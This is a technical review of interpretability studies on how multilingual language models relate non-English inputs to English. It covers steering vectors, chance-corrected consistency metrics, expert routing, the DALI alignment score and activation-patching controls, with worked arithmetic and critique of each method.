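Leaning away from English goes with worse results in many settings. Most of the correlations are strongly negative, but those for HellaSwag rest on ten languages and those for MMLU on 15, so two or three unusual languages could produce them. On Belebele, which has many more languages, the correlations are much weaker, at −0.4 for Qwen 3B, −0.2 for Qwen 7B and zero for Qwen 32B, the largest Qwen model. Correlations with accuracy follow a similar pattern. For the Qwen models, they are −0.5 to −0.7 on MMLU and about −0.9 on HellaSwag, though for Gemma 9B on HellaSwag the correlation is slightly positive.

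### Pushing the states towards English

To test for a causal effect, Lim, Aji and Cohn added a vector to the last-token state while the model was answering:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma\, v^{(j)}_{m \to \text{en}}$$

The vector $v$ points from the states for language $m$ towards those for English, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it is applied. The vectors were estimated from 50 parallel questions per dataset and tested on the remaining questions.

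In Gemma 2B, steering towards English at layers 6 and 10 made the answers more accurate and more consistent with English. Accuracy was highest with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and on Belebele the gains were largest for Latin-script languages in which the model had been weak. The gains on MMLU were smaller. Steering helped the larger models less, and in Qwen 32B it sometimes raised consistency while lowering accuracy. Lim, Aji and Cohn suggest that large models have less room to improve, or that adding a single vector no longer suits the shape of their internal states.

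This is better evidence than the correlations, but it is hard to interpret. The same vector goes into every question in a language, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. It could make the content already in the state easier for later layers to use, as Lim, Aji and Cohn suggest. It could also raise accuracy by correcting a preference for one letter that is stronger in Swahili than in English. Repeating the test with rotated options would show which it is. It is also a little odd that the best strength is 2 or 3. If the vector is the difference between the two languages' average states, $\gamma = 1$ already moves the average Swahili state onto the English one, and higher values push it well past. Testing a vector towards French, or a random one of the same length, would show whether English is special here.

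### Agreement that means little

Rank correlation gives the lower options as much weight as the top one. Suppose a model ranks four animals hen, cow, dog, horse in English. In Swahili it ranks them hen, horse, dog, cow, so its answer is the same, but the correlation with the English ranking is only 0.2. In French it ranks them cow, hen, dog, horse, so its answer is different, but the correlation with English is 0.8. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2025), a set of English tests translated into 61 languages, therefore compares only the top choice.

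Neither version accounts for a model that ignores the question. If a model always ranks the letters in the order A, B, C, D, its consistency is perfect because its rankings are identical in every language, yet it answers about a quarter of the questions correctly. Its positive transfer is also perfect, because the questions whose answer is A are the same in every language. *MultiLoKo* (2025) takes the questions a model answers correctly in at least one of two languages and measures the share it answers correctly in both. The model that always picks A would score 100% on this measure too, while the best real models in *MultiLoKo* scored below 50% on its open-ended questions.

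Accurate models also agree by chance. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly in each of two languages, its errors are independent, and they fall evenly on the three wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the formula, originally for comparing two models. The answers agree when both are right or when both are wrong in the same way:

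$$0.7 \times 0.7 + \frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{3} = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$$

The two languages therefore agree on 52% of the questions with no link between them at all. The usual correction is a kappa score, which compares the observed agreement with the expected one:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}}}{1 - P_{\text{expected}}}$$

An observed agreement of 70% would give a kappa of $(0.70 - 0.52)/0.48$, or about 0.38. But the 52% depends on assumptions that don't hold for real questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some questions are harder in any language. In each row below, accuracy is still 70% in both languages, and the answers are related only through the question.

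| Assumption | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Equally hard questions, errors spread evenly | 52% |
| Equally hard questions, all errors on one tempting option | 58% |
| Half the questions always right, the other half right 40% of the time, errors spread evenly | 64% |

An observed agreement of 64% could therefore mean that the two languages share some processing, or only that the same questions are hard in both. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compares models rather than languages, reduces this problem by calculating chance agreement for each question from the other models' answers. A comparison of two languages could do the same using the model's answers in its other languages.

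Kappa can be computed on the chosen options or on whether each answer is right. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) recommends using the chosen options because this corrects for a model's preference for one answer. If a model picks A 90% of the time regardless of the question, its answers in two languages agree on about 81% of the questions, but the agreement expected by chance is also 81%, so kappa is zero. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) computes kappa on whether each answer is right, which is sensible for mathematics problems with numerical answers. With lettered options in a fixed order, however, a model that always picks A would be right on the same questions in every language and would get a perfect kappa of 1.

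*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy by comparing pairs of answers within three groups: both right, one right, and both wrong. In multiple choice, two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one. Agreement is therefore informative only for questions that the model gets wrong in both languages, where it shows whether the model makes the same mistake.

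Qwen 3B's positive transfer was 0.60 on Belebele and 0.66 on both MMLU and HellaSwag. By the same reasoning, if transfer is the simple share defined above, unrelated answers would score as high as the model's average accuracy, which was 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 respectively. The excess on Belebele would be only 0.08. Negative transfer was 0.28, 0.44 and 0.39, compared with about 0.16 or 0.17 for evenly spread errors. The model therefore repeats its mistakes across languages far more often than that baseline predicts, though tempting wrong options could account for much of this.

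High agreement with English should be interpreted with the same care. Han and colleagues found that a model's answers in other languages match its English answers more often than answers in an average pair of languages match each other. Suppose accuracy is 80% in English and 50% in two other languages. If errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, each of these two languages agrees with English on 43% of the questions, while the two agree with each other on 33%. English would look like the hub only because the model answers correctly more often in English.

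### Comparing option texts of unequal length

A different weakness of the log ratio is that its sign can depend on how word length is treated, even when the state is the same. In an invented example, the English word for an option is one token with a probability of 0.01, and the Swahili word is three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.001 for the Swahili word, so the log ratio is −2.3 and the layer seems to lean towards English. Averaging the log probabilities instead gives an equivalent per-token probability of 0.1 for Swahili and 0.01 for English, so the log ratio is +2.3. Neither method is clearly right, because the later tokens of a word are often easy to predict from the first.

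Tokenizers usually split words into more fragments in languages with little training text, so this problem could also affect the correlations. If the score is higher for texts with many easily predicted fragments, these languages will seem to rely less on English for reasons unrelated to how the model processes the question.

The prompt also favours the native texts. A Swahili prompt lists all four options in Swahili and none in English, so a state can give Swahili words a high probability because they appear in the prompt. Larger models may simply be better at keeping such text available for copying. Since the output is a letter, the model never needs to produce the option's text in either language.

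Bayazit and colleagues get around the length problem by scoring only the start of each word. They also report how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary at each layer, which shows when a reading is close to noise. Qian and Scherrer instead add up the probability of every token in a given script, or of English function words such as "the". When the target language was Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5 to 10% of the probability up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. When it was Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22 and fell back to 3% by layer 33. Patching on the same prompts showed the changes at about the same layers, so in this case the lens was detecting something that affects the output. However, these sums measure the language of the next word, not which option the model is most likely to choose.

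### The model's choice of experts

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can compare languages without turning the model's internal states into words. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a text and its translation go to the same experts, the model is using the same parts for both.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, whose lead author also led the work on Belebele, compared this routing in four models. They ran parallel FLORES texts in English and 12 other languages, and averaged the router's weights over all tokens of each text to get a distribution $q$ over the experts. For each language $\ell$ and layer $j$, they then computed the average divergence from English over $N$ texts:

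$$\text{Div}^{(\ell,j)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\left(q_i^{(\text{en},j)},\, q_i^{(\ell,j)}\right)$$

$D$ is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It is adjusted for the fact that routers spread tokens over fewer experts in later layers. Averaging over tokens accounts for differences in text length, but a language whose words are split into many fragments still has many fragment tokens in its average.

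Divergence was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was also higher in languages the model understood less well. In the middle layers of OLMoE, the correlation between divergence and Belebele accuracy ranged from −0.95 to −0.80. In GPT-OSS-20B it was weaker, from −0.60 to −0.40. OLMoE was trained on English and handles few other languages, French and Chinese among them. Its correlation over 12 languages may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the few languages it handles and the rest.

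Bandarkar and colleagues also identified the experts that each model uses most on English medical or mathematical texts, and raised the router's scores for them in the middle layers while the model answered in other languages. On Global-MMLU's medical questions, average accuracy outside English rose from 68.2 to 69.1% in Qwen3, from 57.8 to 58.8% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 63.8 to 64.5% in GPT-OSS. On MGSM's mathematics problems, the gains were 1.4 to 2.6 points. Accuracy in English mostly stayed level or fell slightly, so the intervention helped mainly where the model had not already been using these experts.

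The gains are small, and each model needed its own settings for the strength of the push and the number of experts. Pushing in layers just outside the middle range lowered accuracy. The experiment also boosted experts for medicine rather than experts for English. It shows that the models use these medical experts too little in some languages, which is narrower than showing that similarity to English improves the answers.

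Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, did the opposite and switched experts off. They used Belebele to find the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that served mainly one language, then blocked them in the early, middle or late layers. The table gives the model's accuracy on MGSM in percent.

| Language | No change | Early layers blocked | Middle layers blocked | Late layers blocked |
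|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

Chen and colleagues infer that the middle layers do work that doesn't depend on the language. The routing data fit this, but the middle layers also had the fewest language-specific experts, so the researchers blocked fewer there. Blocking the same number at each depth would be a fairer test. Swahili still lost almost seven points when they blocked experts in the middle layers, which suggests that a language the model handles poorly relies on its own experts even there.

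### Why more languages do not settle the cause

A correlation across languages has one data point per language, and languages differ in many ways at once. Suppose the amount of training text has a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy and −0.9 with divergence from English, and divergence itself has no effect on accuracy. The two will still be correlated at

$$0.9 \times (-0.9) = -0.81$$

This is within the range for OLMoE. More training text could make a model better at Spanish and make its Spanish states more like its English ones, even if the similarity doesn't contribute to its answers. Adding more languages would make the estimate of −0.81 more precise but would not help identify the cause.

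Kinship between languages could also raise both accuracy and similarity without one causing the other. Spanish, for example, shares an alphabet and many words with English, and is easier to translate from English than Yoruba is. Chen and colleagues found that languages from the same family, or with the same script, used similar experts. Bandarkar and colleagues saw this even in the middle layers, for instance between Bengali and Assamese. They acknowledge that it confounds their correlation, but argue that it explains only a small part, because measuring divergence from Chinese or French gave nearly the same results. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only closeness to English matters, but it doesn't rule out training data as the cause, since a language with plenty of data could be close to all the others with plenty of data.

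Related languages are also not independent observations. If Spanish, Portuguese and Italian behave alike, counting them as three makes a result look more certain than it is. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checked for this when measuring whether the same questions are hard in every language. Removing all Indo-European languages left five of 11 languages for MGSM and three of seven for MMLU, and the agreement did not fall. Shared difficulty is therefore not limited to Indo-European languages, which makes it more likely to inflate raw agreement between distant languages too. Researchers could easily run the same check on log ratios or routing.

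Researchers can also add the amount of training text to the statistical model, as Uppadhyay and colleagues did with a measure of each language's resources. Similarity to English was still the best predictor of accuracy, which is evidence for shared processing. But such a measure only roughly reflects the training data. Comparing questions within one language avoids both this problem and the problem of kinship between languages.

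Another approach is to train new models, which takes more compute. Han and colleagues trained six models of 1.2 billion parameters on English and Chinese, varying the balance between the languages and the amount of parallel text. Parallel text raised both accuracy and consistency, especially when one language dominated. The experiment provides causal evidence about training data, but it doesn't show whether the models became more accurate because their processing became more similar across languages.

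### Language information in every layer

Martins and Dunn seem to challenge the idea of a shared space altogether. Besides comparing European Parliament sentences, they trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the averaged states of Llama 3.2 1B, using 5,000 sentences per language. Its F1 score was 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at all 16 layers. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

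This is partly because layers only add to the residual stream, so traces of the original tokens can survive to the end, and averaging over all tokens collects them. Thai, the only language in the set written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.76.

Tokens are only part of the explanation. Martins and Dunn also collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". They put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each one and averaged only the states of the ambiguous sentence. Its tokens were always the same, but its states changed with the language of the preceding sentence, much more in the middle layers than in the first and last. The middle layers therefore carry information about the language of the context too.

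None of this contradicts a shared space, because a constant offset for each language could explain it, as with the European Parliament sentences. In the simplest case,

$$h(q, \ell) = c(q) + u(\ell)$$

where $c$ depends only on the question and $u$ only on the language. Take two numbers per state, one for content and one for language. Two English questions have the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their Swahili versions have (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The first English question is 2 away from the other English question and 5 away from its own translation. A classifier would identify the language every time, although the content number is exactly the same in both languages. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out shared conceptual information in the middle layers. What they do rule out, at least for this small model, is a middle layer from which the language has disappeared.

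*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* also finds no clean division by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features shared by several of the five languages studied dominated the early layers, although many accounts describe those layers as the most language-specific. The middle layers contained a mix of shared and other features.

The simple sum also suggests a different interpretation of Lim, Aji and Cohn's log ratio. The logit lens turns the whole state into words, so a larger $u$ could make Swahili words more probable even if $c$ were the same as in English. A large model that gives more probability to words in the prompt's language may therefore still use a shared representation of the question, with a larger $u$. But the sum is probably too simple for small models. Steering changes only $u$, so it should not have improved Gemma 2B's answers if later layers used $c$ equally well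 in every language. Unless the steering vector only corrected a preference for certain answer letters, $u$ affects how well the model can use $c$.

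## Replacing a failed run's state with its English counterpart

The state from the English version of a question can contain the answer, unlike Lim, Aji and Cohn's steering vector. Copying that state into a run in another language is therefore a stronger intervention than steering, but harder to interpret. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this on transfer failures, the items that a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They first checked whether the model's states on these items were less like the English ones than usual. Then they copied in the English state and counted how many answers this corrected.

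### Why raw similarity misleads

A language model's states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about. As a toy example, take states of two numbers, where the first is 10 for every text and the second reflects the content. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite content, but their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

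The difference in content barely shows.

In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) calculated each of 116 languages' average similarity to English, once for translated sentences and once for unrelated ones. The two averages were correlated across languages, at 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B. Languages whose translations were more similar to English were usually more similar to it on unrelated sentences too.

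Their MEXA score therefore uses only the order of the similarities. If $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in English, then

$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A sentence counts as aligned if it and its translation are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. With 100 sentences and random similarities, a sentence would have a 1 in 199 chance of passing. MEXA correlated more strongly with a language's Belebele accuracy than raw similarity did (0.93 against 0.77 in Gemma, and 0.84 against 0.65 in Llama).

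These are still comparisons between languages, so the amount of training text in each language could explain the results, as with the routing of experts. Ravisankar and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring individual items and comparing them within one language.

### An alignment score for a single item

Their main score is the Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI. They take the passage and question, add one option at a time, and record the state at the last token of each text. In the example about the hen, the English text ending in "hen" should be closer to the French text ending in "poule" than to the one ending in "vache". Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity at one layer between the English text with option $i$ and the other language's text with option $j$. The item counts as aligned if every matched pair is closer than every mismatched pair:

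$$\text{DALI} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \min_i s_{ii} > \max_{i \neq j} s_{ij}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The stricter form also compares the options within each language. Write $e_{ij}$ for the similarity between the English texts with options $i$ and $j$, and $f_{ij}$ for the same in the other language. Strict DALI is 1 if

$$\min_i s_{ii} > \max_{i \neq j}\{s_{ij},\, e_{ij},\, f_{ij}\}$$

The differences can be very small, as in one Italian item from XCOPA. Its matched pairs had similarities of 0.766 and 0.770 and its mismatched pairs 0.762 and 0.758, so DALI is 1. The two English texts had a similarity of 0.938 to each other and the two Italian texts 0.984, both higher than the matched pairs, so strict DALI is 0.

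A third score, task MEXA, applies the MEXA rule to the passage and question without any options. It compares each item with all the others in the test, while the DALI scores compare only the options within one item. With few options, an item can easily pass by luck. If all orders of the similarities were equally likely, the chance that all $n$ matched pairs come out on top would be

$$P(\text{DALI} = 1) = \frac{1}{\binom{n^2}{n}}$$

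| Score | XStoryCloze, two options | Belebele, four options |
|---|---|---|
| DALI | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,820 |
| Strict DALI | 1 in 15 | 1 in 20,475 |
| Task MEXA | 1 in 3,021 | 1 in 1,799 |

False positives are probably more common than this in practice. A long option usually stays long in translation, and names and numbers often stay the same, so matched pairs can be closer for reasons that have little to do with meaning. In the first version of *Can you map it to English?*, which covered more languages, DALI counted 80% of the Burmese XStoryCloze items as aligned, while strict DALI counted 2% and task MEXA 6%, each at its best layer.

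Strict DALI can err in the other direction, because two English texts that share a whole passage and differ only in the last few words are bound to be very similar. A constant offset between English and Italian could also be enough to make an item fail. Neither form of DALI measures only shared meaning, so it helps that the study reports all three scores.

### Failures are slightly less aligned

Ravisankar and colleagues compared the transfer failures with the items that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both languages. For each score, they chose the layer where the most items were aligned overall, which avoids picking the layer where the two groups differ most. The table gives the share of aligned items among the successes minus the share among the failures, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

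| Test and language | DALI | Strict DALI | Task MEXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Spanish | 7.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Belebele, Italian | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Belebele, French | 5.1 | 6.6 | 11.9* |
| Belebele, German | 6.8 | 4.3 | 14.4* |
| Belebele, Thai | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Belebele, Portuguese | 0.3 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Belebele, Hindi | 8.3* | 0.4 | 6.8* |
| XStoryCloze, Spanish | 3.8* | 0.0 | 0.0 |
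| XStoryCloze, Hindi | 3.3* | 9.5* | 2.0* |
| XCOPA, Italian | 2.1 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| XCOPA, Thai | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The difference is positive in 30 of the 33 combinations and significant in eight. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 33 independent tests, so the association is probably real. But the three scores use the same items, so the tests aren't independent, and five of the eight significant results are in Hindi.

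So few differences are significant partly because the groups are small. Italian has 148 failures on Belebele, and DALI counts about 56% of the Italian items as aligned. With groups this small, a difference has to reach about 7.5 points to be significant, and the observed difference was 5.9. The consistent direction of the differences is therefore more informative than the number of significant results. A difference of a few points would hardly help predict which items will fail, although Ravisankar and colleagues call the association strong.

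The first version of the paper used the same model but reached a more sceptical conclusion, that alignment often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. On Belebele, the DALI difference was positive in 75 of 81 languages, but on XStoryCloze only one of ten languages had a significant difference on any score (Telugu, on DALI). The first version gave the model five worked examples before each question, while the prompts in the published version contain an instruction and a single question. Changing the prompt changes which items count as failures, which is apparently enough to change the result for Hindi stories.

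The first version also notes that failures may differ from successes in difficulty, length or topic. A long, complex passage could lower both alignment and accuracy without one causing the other. Comparing items within a language does not solve this problem, which is a good reason to intervene on the states directly.

### Copying the English state into the failed run

DALI's texts end in different words, so they have no shared final token to patch. For this experiment, Ravisankar and colleagues labelled the options with letters and ended every prompt with "Answer:" and a space. The tokeniser makes the space its own token, so in every language the last token is the space and the one before it is the colon.

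Because the answers are letters, it is also easy to find a good control, which is an unrelated question with the same answer. For example, one Belebele question is about how people usually play the sport of fencing, and the right option is "In a duel format". An unrelated question with that answer in free text would be hard to find, but about a quarter of all four-option questions have the same correct letter.

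For each transfer failure, the researchers copied the English state at either the colon or the space into the other language's run, one layer at a time. An answer counted as corrected if the right letter then scored higher than the other three. Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they limited the experiment to Llama 3.1 8B and the languages it officially supports.

Up to layer 13, patching the colon corrected few of the 148 Italian failures from Belebele. The number corrected jumped at layer 14, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped steeply after about layer 25. Patching the space corrected few failures up to layer 15, many more from layer 16 and almost all by the last layer. The information that decides the answer therefore seems to reach the colon first and the space about two layers later. Qian and Scherrer, whose prompts end at the colon, also found that content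 began to transfer at layer 14 in this model.

The experiment's setup guarantees the near-perfect result at the last layer. After that layer, the answer depends only on the last token's state, so replacing the Italian state with the English one reproduces the English run's scores exactly, and the researchers had selected items that the English run got right. The replacement would work just as well if the model's states for the two languages had nothing in common in earlier layers.

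Patching the colon's state after the last layer can't correct any answers, because the model doesn't use that state to predict the token after the space. The drop after layer 25 suggests that the space's state already contains the relevant information from the colon by then. Patches in the very early layers are uninformative too, because both runs start from the same vector for the same token. Only the middle layers can show whether the English run has computed something that the Italian run has not.

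### The same-letter control

Ravisankar and colleagues tested whether the English state was only passing on an answer letter. They repeated every patch with a state from an unrelated English question that the model answered correctly and that had the same correct letter. In their example, the French question asks which sound a dog makes, and the answer, "Ouaf", is option B. The control state comes from an English question about who painted *The Persistence of Memory*, where "Dali" is also option B. If both states correct the French answer, the English counterpart may be supplying only the letter B.

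The options kept their usual order, so the control matches the correct option's position in the list as well as its letter. If a state encoded only that position, such as "second", states from either donor would work equally well.

At layer 14, replacing the state at the colon with the state from the same question in English corrected 102 of the 148 Italian failures (68.9%). Ravisankar and colleagues attribute 61 of those corrections (41.2% of the failures) to the matching question alone. A state from a different question with the same answer letter might also have produced the other 41. The remaining 46 answers stayed wrong.

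The exact meaning of the 61 is slightly unclear. The text describes them as items that only the matching state corrected, but the plotted values are the difference between two correction rates. In that case, the control corrected 41 items, which may not all be among the 102 that the matching state corrected. The number that only the matching state corrected is therefore between 61 (if the 102 include all 41) and 102 (if they include none). A cross-table of the two outcomes would give the exact number.

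The control's 41 corrections at layer 14 aren't good evidence that a letter was transferred, because guessing would produce almost as many. If the unrelated state erased what the Italian run had worked out and the model then picked one of the four letters at random, it would be right on about 37 of the 148 items. This result fits the two-stage account, in which the model chooses an option first and labels it later. The matching state did far better, so it must contain something specific to the question.

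This advantage appears in only a few middle layers, in Italian and the other languages. In late layers, the control corrects almost as many answers as the matching state does, because the last-token state there mostly determines the letter. At the final layer, both must correct every answer, since both donor runs chose the right letter.

### Could the matching state just hold a stronger letter?

The control matches the letter but not how strongly the English run favours it. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 90% on the matching English question and 50% on the unrelated one. The state from the matching question could then correct a wrong Italian answer where the control state fails to, even if both states held only a letter.

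This is unlikely to explain the result at layer 14, where the control showed little sign of carrying a letter, but it is more of a concern in the later layers. The bias could also run the other way. Items that fail in Italian are probably harder than average in English too, so a control question drawn from all the English successes would carry its letter more strongly than the matching question does. Choosing control questions with the same letter and a similar probability would remove the doubt.

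Ravisankar and colleagues also measured how certain the model was after a correction, using the entropy of its answer:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With four answer letters, entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one letter and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. On French Belebele items, the answers corrected by the matching state had lower entropy than those corrected by the control. The paper takes this as a sign that shared meaning stabilises the decision. A matching state that encoded the answer letter more strongly would also lower the entropy, so the measure doesn't separate the two explanations. Most of the averages were between about 0.95 and 1.3, so many of the corrected answers were far from certain.

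### The items that went the other way

The focus on failures leaves out the many items that a model answers correctly in the other language. Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 of the 900 Belebele items correctly in English and 624 in Italian. Of the 723, it got 148 wrong in Italian, so it answered $723 - 148 = 575$ correctly in both languages. It got the other $624 - 575 = 49$ Italian successes wrong in English. The same subtraction works for the other languages.

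| Language | Right in both | Right only in English | Right only in this language | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 614 | 109 | 41 | 136 |
| French | 608 | 115 | 40 | 137 |
| Spanish | 588 | 135 | 47 | 130 |
| German | 586 | 137 | 44 | 133 |
| Italian | 575 | 148 | 49 | 128 |
| Thai | 482 | 241 | 17 | 160 |
| Hindi | 466 | 257 | 33 | 144 |

The model answers 148 items correctly only in English and 49 only in Italian, so English leads by 99. Making every Italian state match its English counterpart would correct the 148 and lose the 49. Ravisankar and colleagues patched only the failures, so they could not observe such losses, but they warn that pushing a model towards English could erase valuable local knowledge.

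Patching the Italian state into the English run for the 49 items would be a useful test. If this patch worked at the same layer and about as often, the middle layers would carry an answer equally well in both directions, and English would have no special role. If it failed while the patches from English worked, that would support the idea that other languages depend on an English-like representation. The comparison would be rough with only 49 items, but all seven languages together provide 271 cases.

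The 49 items also give a rough estimate of how many English successes were lucky. A model that guesses at random in both languages is as likely to be right only in English as only in Italian. If all 49 Italian-only successes came from such guesses, about 49 of the 148 transfer failures (a third) would too. In Thai, the same reasoning gives 17 of 241, or 7%.

When the English answer is a lucky guess, the English state contains no better understanding of the question, but copying it can still produce the right letter because the guess is copied too. The same-letter control doesn't fully remove this problem, since a guess that favours one option for its content is also specific to the question. The estimate is probably too high if some of the 49 are real Italian successes, for instance because the translation is clearer than the original. Asking the English question with its options in several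 orders would identify many of the guesses directly.

### What choosing only failures does to the result

Every receiving run was wrong before the patch, so a patch could only raise the number of correct answers. Any disturbance that makes the model choose a different letter will correct some of the wrong answers. The right baseline for the matching state's 68.9% is therefore the 25% expected from random choices, or the control, rather than zero.

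The benefit could also be much smaller over the whole test. Suppose the patch at layer 14 corrects 102 Italian failures but spoils a tenth of the 575 shared successes and half of the 49 Italian-only ones. The net gain would be $102 - 58 - 25 = 19$ items, or about two percentage points. These losses are invented, but running the same patch on the successes would measure the real ones.

Another problem is that when the right and wrong letters have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the calculation can reverse the answer. Qian and Scherrer used a standard evaluation program to choose 943 Belebele failures for Gemma 3 4B, then re-ran them in their patching code, which does the arithmetic slightly differently. Without any patch, the model answered 10% of the supposed failures correctly. Its accuracy on the successful versions, which should have been 100%, was 87%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures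 were 2% and 98%, so the effect is probably small in the model that Ravisankar and colleagues used.

The patching protocol in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) includes a check that copies a run's own state back into itself. This should change nothing, so any change in the answers must come from the procedure.

Bad translations are more common among the failures than in the full test. Suppose 5% of the Italian items, or 45, have a serious translation error. The model would answer about 36 of them correctly in English. If the errors made it miss half of these in Italian, 18 of the 148 failures, or 12%, would be bad translations. Patching would appear to repair these failures too. Someone who reads Italian could check all 148 items in a few days at most, which is much less work than reviewing all 900.

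### Does the failure come from a lack of alignment?

Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is mainly responsible for the wrong answers. The patch supports a narrower claim, that the English state at those layers is often enough to produce the right answer. Replacing a state can correct an error whatever caused it. For example, if the correct answer is B, an Italian run might represent the question well but favour A, and an English state that favours B strongly enough would still correct it.

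The alignment scores and the patches also use different states. DALI compares texts that end in a single option, while the patch replaces the state at the end of a prompt that lists all four options with their letters. If misalignment causes the failures, the English state should correct unaligned items more often than aligned ones, at least relative to the control. The researchers already have both measurements for each failure, so they could test this without running the model again.

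They do describe one such item, a Hindi story from XStoryCloze about a medical student who fails a test by one point and keeps studying hard. The correct ending is the one in which she later passes. DALI counts the item as aligned, but strict DALI does not. Patching the last token corrected the answer only at layer 30, near the end of the model, where a patch mostly carries over the answer letter. They interpret the item as a false positive under DALI that strict DALI avoids. That is reasonable, but one item can't show that low alignment generally goes with correction only at late layers.

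Other work gives some reason to doubt that more alignment always helps. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that alignment scores did not reliably indicate better performance in encoders, models that read a whole text at once and don't generate new text. In most comparisons, the training changes that would improve alignment were almost unrelated to those that would improve the task. In *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026) improved a model's results in its weaker languages by adjusting selected neurons while it ran. They conclude that transfer works through "functional divergence rather than strict alignment". Neither result contradicts the patching experiment, since a state can contain what the model needs without being close to the English one.

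English was also the only donor language, so the experiment can't show whether a correction requires an English-like state or just any state that leads to the right answer. German would be an obvious alternative donor, because the model answered 630 items correctly in German, and some of these must be among the Italian failures if its errors differ at all between the two languages. If German states corrected those items as often as English ones did, the corrections would not depend on closeness to English. Qian and Scherrer took about 60% of their Belebele donor runs from languages other than English, such as Chinese and Russian, and the answers transferred in that experiment too.

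## Testing whether a transferred state carries content, language or a letter

A patch copies everything in a last-token state, so if it corrects an answer, the cause could be the meaning of the question, the language the donor run was about to write in, or just an answer letter. Qian and Scherrer separate some of these by repeating each patch with four kinds of donor in two tasks: translation, where the model writes a sentence and may use the wrong language, and Belebele, where it outputs a letter. The translation results separate language from content fairly well. A state that held only the answer letter would also have produced the Belebele results, even though they look clearer than the translation results.

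### Pairing a bad translation with a good one

The main model is the pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For translation, Qian and Scherrer took sentences available in many languages and put five worked examples before each. Every prompt ends with the name of the target language and a colon. They looked for sentences that the model translates badly in one direction and well in another. In the largest contrast used to study language switches, the receiving run translates a sentence from Kashmiri into Chinese, and the donor run translates the same sentence from Hindi into English.

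Translations counted as failures or successes based on their scores from xCOMET-XL, a trained scoring model, with different cutoffs for each of the 22 contrasts. For Kashmiri and Hindi into English, a failure had to score below 0.5 and a success at least 0.9. For Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish into English, the cutoffs were 0.9 and 1.0, so some of those failures may have only small flaws.

In seven contrasts, both runs write in the same language, so a patch can't change the language and any improvement must come from something else. In nine, the source language is the same but the target language differs, and in the remaining six, both differ. The patch is applied only while the model produces the first token of its translation, but it can still affect later tokens through attention to the patched position.

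### Four donors

Let $r_i$ be the receiving run's last-token state for item $i$ at some layer, and $h_i$ the donor run's state for the same item. A bar marks the average over all items in a contrast.

| Donor | State after the patch | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $h_i$ | The language and this item's content |
| Shuffled | $h_k$, from another item $k$ | The language and another item's content |
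| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar h$ | Whatever the successful runs have in common |
| Mean difference | $r_i + (\bar h - \bar r)$ | The average shift from failure to success, added to the item's own state |

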